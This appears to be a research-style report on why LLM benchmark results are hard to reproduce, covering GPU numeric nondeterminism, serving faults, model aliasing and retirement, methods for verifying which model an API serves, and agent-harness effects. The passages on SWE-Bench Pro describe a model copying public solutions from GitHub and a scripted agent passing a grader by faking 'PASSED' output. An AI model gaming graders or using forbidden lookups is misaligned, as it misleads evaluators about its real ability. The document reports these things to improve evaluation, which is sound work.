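Running everything in FP32 removes most of the variation but takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it, so that all the arithmetic is in FP32. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With either LayerCast or full FP32, the model solved exactly 13 of the 30 AIME'24 problems in all six A100 set-ups.

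LayerCast makes the rounding differences much smaller but does not eliminate them, because the library still selects a different kernel for each chip. When Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications through it on three chips, the A100 and L40S gave different bits for all seven. Their own system, ReproFuse, gave identical bits on all three chips for all seven. ReproFuse uses the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow IEEE 754, instead of tensor cores. It also fixes the order of every sum based only on the size of the matrices, so the order does not depend on the type of chip or the number of processors.

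ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. It is faster because it converts each weight inside the processor, so the chip reads 16 bits per weight from memory instead of 32. Avoiding tensor cores still makes it slower than it could be. In a test of the kernels alone, a version that used tensor cores was 2.4 times as fast at generating answers and 5.6 times as fast at reading prompts, but it gave different results on different chips.

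Under LayerCast, at most 0.51% of questions got different text on different chips. Under ReproFuse, one question did, in one of the twelve combinations, and its final answer stayed the same. Cooper and colleagues explain these rates by comparing two quantities at each token: the gap *g* between the top two scores, and the amount Δ by which a change of chip shifts that gap. Small gaps are rare, and their frequency is roughly proportional to their size:

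P(g ≤ x) ≈ ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17

A shift changes the token if it is larger than the gap and in the right direction, which happens with a probability of about p = ½ρ|Δ| per token. Over an answer of *L* tokens, the probability of at least one change is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. With ρ = 0.1 and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the median BF16 shift of 0.063 gives a 96% chance that the text changes. LayerCast's median shift of 0.000036 between the H100 and the other chips gives a chance of about 0.2%. Each tenfold gain in precision makes changes about ten times rarer, but they remain possible unless the results agree exactly.

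ReproFuse covers only the linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of the model's arithmetic. Attention, normalisation and sampling still run on kernels that can differ between chips, and a difference in attention on the H100 caused the one remaining change of text. The gap between the top two scores was identical on the A100 and L40S at 98.4% of token positions, but the gap on the H100 matched theirs at only 9.6%. Cooper and colleagues did not test models spread over several chips, as the largest ones are, or chips from manufacturers other than NVIDIA. For ordinary sums, NVIDIA's CUB library has a mode that guarantees the same result on different NVIDIA chips by grouping the numbers by size into fixed ranges before adding them.

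Cooper and colleagues also found apparent differences between chips that the hardware did not cause. The standard prompt template for the open-weight Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, some chips received one date and some the next, and up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between chips when none would have with the same date. They fixed the date for all their reported results. Such a mistake would be harder for an outsider to catch when testing a closed model, because the provider may add text to the prompt that the outsider cannot see.

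### When the differences cancel

If only rounding changes, there is no obvious reason for scores to rise rather than fall. Suppose a new chip changes the marks on a fraction *f* of *n* questions, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The net change in the score has a standard deviation of √(f/n). If 20% of the marks change, that is 8 percentage points on a test of 30 questions but only 2 points on a test of 500. Yuan and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The model whose accuracy varied by 9.15 points on AIME'24 varied by 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

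Averaging many answers to each question also reduces the variation between set-ups. When Yuan and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with 64 sampled answers per question, AIME'24 accuracy in the six A100 set-ups stayed between 54.2% and 55.2% in BF16. The range in FP32 was slightly wider, so higher precision gave no visible benefit with this many samples.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) makes the broadest comparison between manufacturers, testing open-weight models on questions about documents. At temperature 0, the accuracy of each of seven models differed by 0.24 to 0.94 points between NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI300X. For the six models where Roig made the comparison, changing the temperature on one type of chip had a larger effect than changing the manufacturer. The largest difference between manufacturers in how often a model invented answers was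 2.58 points, but two H200 servers running the same model differed by 2.38.

DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception. On documents of 32,000 tokens, it invented answers to 14.4% of the trick questions on the AMD servers at three temperature settings, and to 6.4% to 8.4% on the NVIDIA servers. Its overall accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower on AMD. Roig suspects the serving software, because the two sets of servers ran versions of vLLM about two months apart. Such a difference shifts results in one direction, so adding more questions would give a more precise estimate of the shift but would not average it out.

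Small benchmarks are harder to interpret. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same open-weight models on five computing clusters and found that AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging over seeds. But changing the seed alone gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in their tests. An average of ten runs would have a standard error of about 1.6 to 4.7 points, so chance could explain much of the spread between clusters. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared repeated runs of Qwen3-14B on H800 chips alone with runs on a mixture of chips. The average on GPQA-Diamond fell from 61.7% to 60.1%, which is just within the combined margin of error, and individual runs varied more on the mixture.

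### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic serves its closed Claude models on three families of chips: NVIDIA's, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. It says it aims to give users answers of the same quality on each. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse that August and early September. One misdirected requests, and the other two occurred only on TPUs.

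The routing error began on August 5, when some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in) of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than average.

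On August 25, a faulty setting on the TPU servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some got obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic does not give the share of requests affected.

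The remaining fault came from a mismatch between number formats. Claude's token probabilities were in BF16, but Google's compiler, which translates the model's code for the TPU, converted some operations to FP32 for speed. Different operations could then give different results for which token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic had noticed this at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku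 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but again did not report the share of requests affected. It switched to an exact method and moved some operations to FP32, which made the model slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still give a correct final answer. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered an average score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the chance variation on a test of a few hundred questions. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the failed conversations. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. It has since developed evaluations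 that better distinguish working from broken versions, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the servers that customers use.

The effect on an outside test would have depended on which company served the model. The two TPU faults did not affect customers using Claude through Amazon or Google. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. A researcher testing Sonnet 4 through Google at the end of August 2025 would almost certainly have missed the routing error, which affected up to one in six requests on Anthropic's own service.

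## How can an outsider know which model an API is serving?

A researcher who repeats a test on a closed model sends the same model name and has to trust that the same model will respond. Since December 1, 2026, Google has routed requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model from a different product line. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of companies' announcements, the newer model also does not accept sampling parameters and replaces the reasoning budget with a choice of levels. A researcher who changed an old script just enough to keep it running could publish results for Gemini 2.5 Pro that came from another model with a different amount of reasoning.

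### Aliases and snapshots

An alias is a model name that the provider can switch from one version to another. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes auto-updated aliases that always point to the latest stable version. Google switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. If an experiment used an alias, it can be hard to work out afterwards which version was behind it. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asks when the alias gpt-4o began to point to the snapshot from August 2024. One reply lists the snapshot behind each alias, but not when each one changed.

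An outsider can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its names with that generation. OpenAI's documentation lists the undated name for GPT-6 Astra under "snapshots and aliases", so the listing doesn't show which of the two it is.

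A snapshot fixes the model's weights, but the provider can still change the system around them. Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. A stricter safety classifier can turn an answer into a refusal. A routing change can send requests to the wrong servers, as happened to some Claude users in August 2025. Providers can also change a default system prompt or reasoning level, and an outsider who relied on the default would see a different score but not the cause.

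Companies that host open-weight models may also compress them to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine such companies, of which only two disclosed a practice that could alter the model's answers. Together AI mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests.

### How long a model stays available

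The three largest American developers all withdraw old models, but they give different periods of notice. The table draws on OpenAI's current policy, the current policy in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and Google's release notes. The notice period for Google's preview models comes from a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

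| Developer | Minimum notice | Recent case | Later requests to the old name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: notice on October 14, 2026, shutdown on January 14, 2027 | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on September 30, 2026, retirement on November 30 | Fail |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews; individual dates for stable models | Gemini 2.5 Pro: notice on November 2, 2026, rerouting on December 1 | Fail for some models; go to a newer model for others |

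These promises have limits. OpenAI is giving three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, although its policy promises six for generally available models. The policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's list does not cite such a reason for either model. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months' notice, while the current version promises 60 days. Google wrote on September 18 that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice, but it deprecated two of them six weeks later. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 Google was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

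A failed request is better for reproducibility than one answered by a different model, because the researcher notices the failure. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so they may keep a model available longer than Anthropic does. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has given no date.

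OpenAI's withdrawal of its coding model Codex in March 2023 interrupted research that relied on it. According to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, OpenAI announced on a Monday that support would end that Thursday. After complaints, it let researchers apply for access for a limited period of unstated length. OpenAI advised other users to move to GPT-3.5, but they could not use it to check Codex results, because a different answer might have meant either that the original paper was wrong or that the two models differed.

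### Early evidence of drift

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of how a model can change while its name stays the same. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks, at a temperature of 0.1. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of its measures.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
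|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Count the "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Write code, tested exactly as returned | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Write code, tested after removing other text | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |

The two rows on code show that a drop in score can be misleading. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, which made them fail when software tried to run the whole answer. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June snapshot solved more problems than the March one. Formatting also exaggerated a gain in their test of an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the agent software had been unable to read the format of the March answers.

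The first version of the paper did not include the corrected code scores, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the paper had shown a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Developers rarely repeat pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, but they regularly fine-tune a model, which changes how it responds. The article also pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original prime test were prime. Its own test on 500 composite numbers found that neither version of GPT-4 was really checking whether a number was prime, as the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

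Chen and colleagues' revised paper, which the table follows, added 500 composite numbers and still found a large drop. That does not settle the dispute, because these composites were very different from the newsletter's, which were all products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a prime factor below 30. A model could therefore do well on the revised test by spotting easy factors and guessing "prime" for everything else. The June version did clearly stop working through the steps, even when the prompt asked it to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

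Either case is a problem for someone trying to repeat a published score, but the distinction matters for conclusions about what the model can do. The largest drops also came from tests that were sensitive to format or to whether the model reasoned before answering. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT monthly and daily on 21 standard benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts it found as below 5%. Chen and colleagues themselves compared two labelled snapshots. Their comparison shows what could happen to someone using an alias, but it is not evidence that OpenAI changed a model within a snapshot.

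### One set of weights, many providers

An outsider cannot separate the effect of a closed model's weights from the effect of the system serving it. With an open-weight model, many companies host the same weights, so any consistent difference in scores between them must come from how they serve the model. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, Zhipu's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 through a range of providers on GPQA-Diamond, averaging four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model, though by varying amounts.

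Several faults were unrelated to the model's knowledge. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers before reaching the token limit. Others enforced a lower limit than they advertised, so a model stopped mid-reasoning even though the request allowed more tokens. Gpt-oss needs over 32,000 tokens for some GPQA-Diamond questions, so Epoch AI had to exclude providers whose limits were too low. A few answers ran past a ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated the same passage until it ran out of tokens. The provider described earlier ignored the requested reasoning effort.

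Many providers also rejected requests because of rate limits, especially for GLM-4.6. Epoch AI marked persistent failures as wrong, which substantially lowered those providers' scores. The comparison therefore measures how reliable a service is as well as how faithfully it runs the model. A tester who resubmitted every failed request would find smaller differences.

Providers served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI attributes this to the bugs that usually accompany a release and disappear over the following weeks. Independent testers want to publish results as soon as a model comes out, so they tend to test it before these bugs are fixed. Epoch AI concludes that the choice of provider is the largest source of variation in scores for open models. Scores can also vary with the API format used to connect to a single provider. MiniMax, a Chinese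 developer, reported a 23-percentage-point difference between its own format and OpenAI's widely used one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

None of this required anyone to cheat, and the same faults could go unnoticed in a closed model's service.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues developed a statistical test for whether an API serves the model it names. The user collects one set of answers from the API and another from a trusted reference, such as a local copy of the weights, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The test checks whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution. It does not require grading the answers for correctness, so it works on any task.

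The test measures the similarity *k* of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It combines three averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average *k* within the reference set + average *k* within the API set − 2 × average *k* between the sets

Suppose the answer is a single token. The reference model outputs "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the API's model outputs them 80% and 20% of the time. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two from the API with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The distance between the two distributions is 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if they were the same.

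The distance between two sets of samples is never exactly zero, even when both come from the same model, so the user needs to know how large a distance chance alone would produce. One way to estimate this is to mix the two sets, divide them at random many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than 95% of these, the user counts it as a difference, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

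Gao and colleagues tried the test on open-weight models that they had altered by quantizing them or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected the alteration in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 training examples.

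They then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for under a dollar each. Hosts usually return text instead of tokens, so the audit compared characters, which makes differences harder to find. It accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit weights as genuine and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%. It still flagged 11 of the 31, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. All of Perplexity's versions failed, and all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

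A failed test does not prove that a company substituted another model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its sample answers repeated one another much more than the reference answers did, which a lower temperature could explain. The distance also only partly predicts differences in accuracy, accounting for about 39% of their variation on a coding benchmark.

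Later tests are designed to get more information from less text. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test (2025) draws about 100 answers to each prompt from a local copy of the model and ranks the API's answer among them by probability. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) repeatedly asks for, say, a random number between 1 and 100. Models return some numbers much more often than others, the pattern is stable, and each answer is only one token long. The question is also so ordinary that a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise it as a test and send it to the genuine model.

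*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows why such special prompts help. A simple text classifier using Gao and colleagues' published answers separated 4-bit from 16-bit versions of Llama 3 70B perfectly, but did no better than chance on Llama 3 8B. On ordinary passages, it identified which of nine providers had produced the text 13% of the time, against 11% for guessing. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) likewise found that text-only tests struggle to detect quantization.

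### Replaying answers on the original weights

Someone who has the weights can check individual answers more closely. Rerunning the prompt and comparing the text would make honest providers fail, because rounding differences between servers can change the output. Newer methods instead compare numbers from inside the computation and allow for small discrepancies.

With *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider sends a short fingerprint of the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. Small differences in the activations change the fingerprint only slightly, so using different chips does not cause false alarms. *TOPLOC* reports that it detected every change of model, prompt or number format in its experiments, with no false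 positives. However, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect smaller deviations such as quantization.

They also point out that a provider could get past any check of activations by writing the answer with a cheap model, feeding that text through the genuine model and sending the resulting fingerprint. The fingerprint would be correct even though the genuine model had chosen none of the tokens.

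Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking the choice of tokens. It uses the way most serving software samples. For every token *i* in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number g(i), determined by the seed, and selects the token with the highest value of z(i) + T·g(i), where z(i) is the token's score and *T* the temperature. This gives the same probabilities as the softmax. A checker with the same seed can reproduce the random numbers exactly, so an honest provider's choices can differ from the checker's only because of rounding. For each token *t* in the provider's answer, the checker calculates how far it falls short of the best one:

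margin = max over *i* of [z(i) + T·g(i)] − [z(t) + T·g(t)]

If the checker's best token has a value of 5.20 and the provider's token has 5.17, the margin is 0.03, which rounding could easily cause. A margin of 2 would be suspicious. In practice over 98% of tokens match, giving a margin of zero, so the checker averages the margin over many tokens and compares the result with the range found on trusted machines. The check takes less computing time than generating the answer again, because the model can process a finished text many tokens at a time.

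Karvonen and colleagues found that 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit models from the advertised ones almost perfectly. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were also enough to detect a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The small temperature change was harder to detect in Qwen3-30B when the trusted machines included both A100 and H200 chips. A checker that has to tolerate more variation among legitimate outputs can miss larger deviations.

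A second version, Activation-DiFR, sends compressed activations as *TOPLOC* does, but reaches similar accuracy with 25% to 75% less data. It needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit model but, like *TOPLOC*, it does not check sampling. Token-DiFR needs no cooperation from the provider if the provider allows greedy decoding, because there is no seed to share. Karvonen and colleagues used it this way to test several companies that host Llama 3.1 8B.

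### What works without the weights

Most of these methods are of no use to an outsider testing a closed model, because they start from a copy of the weights.

| Method | What the checker needs | Use on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on text | Answers from the API and from a trusted source | Only to compare the API with its own past or with another host |
| Rank-based test | Answers and the weights | None |
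| Token-DiFR | The weights, and either greedy answers or a known seed | None, unless the developer shares the weights |
| *TOPLOC* and Activation-DiFR | The weights and fingerprints from the provider | None, unless the developer shares the weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof from the provider | Possible in principle, but far too slow |
| Trusted hardware | A provider that runs the model on it | Possible if the provider adopts it |

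A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, cites a system that handles models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes just under 15 minutes to prove a single pass through the model. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days of preparation.

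Trusted hardware is a more practical way to verify which model is running. The model runs in a sealed part of the chip, which issues a signed statement of the software and weights it has loaded. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes this as the most robust defence against substitution. The provider would have to adopt it and publish identifying codes for its weights and serving software, so that outsiders could check the statement against them.

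An outsider can look for changes without the provider's help. *From Models to Services* notes that, for a closed model, statistical tests can only compare an API with its own earlier answers. Gao and colleagues' test needs only a few hundred saved answers, so a researcher could store a set with a published result and collect a new set before anyone tries to repeat the result. The same test could compare a reseller with the developer's own API, or two companies that host the same closed model, though it would not show which of the two was at fault. It also cannot distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or safety filter. Someone who saved no answers before a change has nothing to compare the API with.

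## How much do scaffolds and computing resources change an agent's score?

Repeating a test of an agent takes more than access to the same model. A model answering a multiple-choice question only has to return text, but an agent works on a computer for minutes or hours, running commands, installing software and reading the results. Its score therefore depends on that computer and on the scaffold (also called a harness).

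Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 has written instructions, a container (an isolated environment with its own files and software), a reference solution, a grader that runs tests once the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processors. A capable model can fail because the container runs out of memory, the API is too slow for the time limit, a file is no longer available to download, or the grader rejects a valid solution. The final score does not separate these failures from the model's own mistakes.

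### Memory and processors

Anthropic began to study the problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, February 2026) attributes the mismatch to how Anthropic's servers enforced the recommended resources. Container software has separate settings for the amount of memory it reserves for a container and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount recommended for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The company that hosts the leaderboard's containers lets them exceed their allocation temporarily.

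Anthropic ran one Claude model with one scaffold on the same tasks under six computing resource settings. The strictest enforced the recommended amounts exactly (1x), and the most generous had no cap. Between these two settings, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the score rose by 6 percentage points. If resources made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

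Most of the score gain came above 3x, when few errors were left to eliminate. Raising the cap from 1x to 3x cut the error rate from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly (p = 0.40) because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut the error rate by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, about 2 points of that rise must have come from attempts that would not have crashed at 3x.

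Headroom up to about three times the specification therefore makes the test more reliable, because it prevents accidental crashes without making the tasks easier. Beyond that, extra headroom lets agents succeed with methods that the original limits ruled out. The task bn-fit-modify, for example, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the standard data-science libraries, which are large. This works with plenty of memory, but under tight limits the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes much less memory.

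Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher limit for each task, set close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. Until testers do this, it advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, though its size varied. Anthropic did not rigorously test models from other companies, but Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs did. For *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), they ran closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times with the benchmark's limits and five times with no limits on memory or time. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with a margin of error of about 4 points on most scores.

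| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6 | 66.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 1.8 |

Removing the limits can also change how models compare. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same under the limits, but GPT-5.2 was 8 points ahead without them. Opus 4.6 also overtook GPT-5.3, although chance could explain that change. Most of the gains came from a handful of tasks on which agents had repeatedly run out of time.

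The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. Anthropic also tested agents ten times on each of 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in existing Python projects. Scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory.

### Time limits and slow servers

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's scaffold, Gemini CLI, to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard one. Making the time limit 32 times as long removed most of that gap and shrank the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Codex had scored higher mainly because it made the models faster,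 so they completed more tasks within the original limit.

A time limit also makes the score depend on how quickly the API responds. Suppose a task has a 30-minute limit and requires 60 calls to the model plus 10 minutes of running programs. If each call takes 15 seconds, the agent finishes in 25 minutes. If each takes 25 seconds, it needs 35 minutes and fails, even though the model would have produced the same answers.

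Anthropic noticed that its pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the API is slower when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured the effect. A developer can avoid this by reserving servers for its evaluations. Outside evaluators usually share servers with the public, so they can only spread their runs over several days and hope the differences average out. Evaluators can also slow down their own agents by running several containers on one machine. Gupta and colleagues found that this divided the machine's network bandwidth, so downloads took longer and left less time for the task.

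Benchmark designers disagree about whether running out of time should count as an agent's failure. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific problems, sets strict time limits, with a median of eight hours, to avoid rewarding endless retries. It gives zero for timeouts, refusals and scaffold errors. On one problem, a system got full marks three times, 64.2 once and zero once for a timeout, which lowered its average to 72.8. Scoring timeouts as zero is reasonable for judging a finished product, since a customer would also get no answer. It is harder to defend as a measure of the model, because an outsider running the same model over a slower connection would get a lower score.

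### Network access and grading

An agent with internet access may find the solution online instead of working it out. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, uses 731 real software changes whose solutions are public. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

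Even with the network blocked, an agent may be able to look up the fix, because the original containers include each project's future history. When Gupta and colleagues removed that history, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.3 points, while some other models' scores barely changed. Two testers using the same tasks can therefore get scores several points apart if they download different containers.

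A grader can pass bad work or reject correct work. SWE-Bench Pro's original grader ran in the container that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without editing any source code, by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". The same grader rejected correct work when an agent had edited a file that the hidden tests needed to change, which happened in 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 combined. The new version applies the agent's changes to a fresh container and runs the tests there.

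### Scaffolds, prompts and API formats

Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. The gap was larger in an older case. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its open-weight R1-0528 with a scaffold called Agentless, but Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, measured 33% with Epoch AI's tools. They found that some models often failed to call those tools correctly, which ended the attempt.

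Models get used to particular tools during training. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT models tend to edit files with a command that takes changes in a special format, and that Grok 4.2 had trouble when the file viewer added line numbers. The same prompt can also affect models differently. Telling Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls encouraged them to test their ideas instead of reasoning at length, but Gemini and Grok models often responded by making empty calls until they reached the number. A general request to use tools as much as possible worked better for Gemini and Grok.

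The API format can also affect an agent's score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface, compared with the older Chat Completions format that most companies support. This is much smaller than the 23-point difference that MiniMax found on tau-bench. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic offers only some of its features through the OpenAI-compatible format, so using one format for every model is convenient but may put some of them at a disadvantage.

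More recent experiments suggest that the scaffold often matters less than these examples imply. Earlier comparisons mostly ran each model and scaffold combination once, so they couldn't separate the scaffold's effect from ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best.

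There were exceptions. With the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on a larger set of 445 tasks. A likely cause is that OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. Dan and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds each. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

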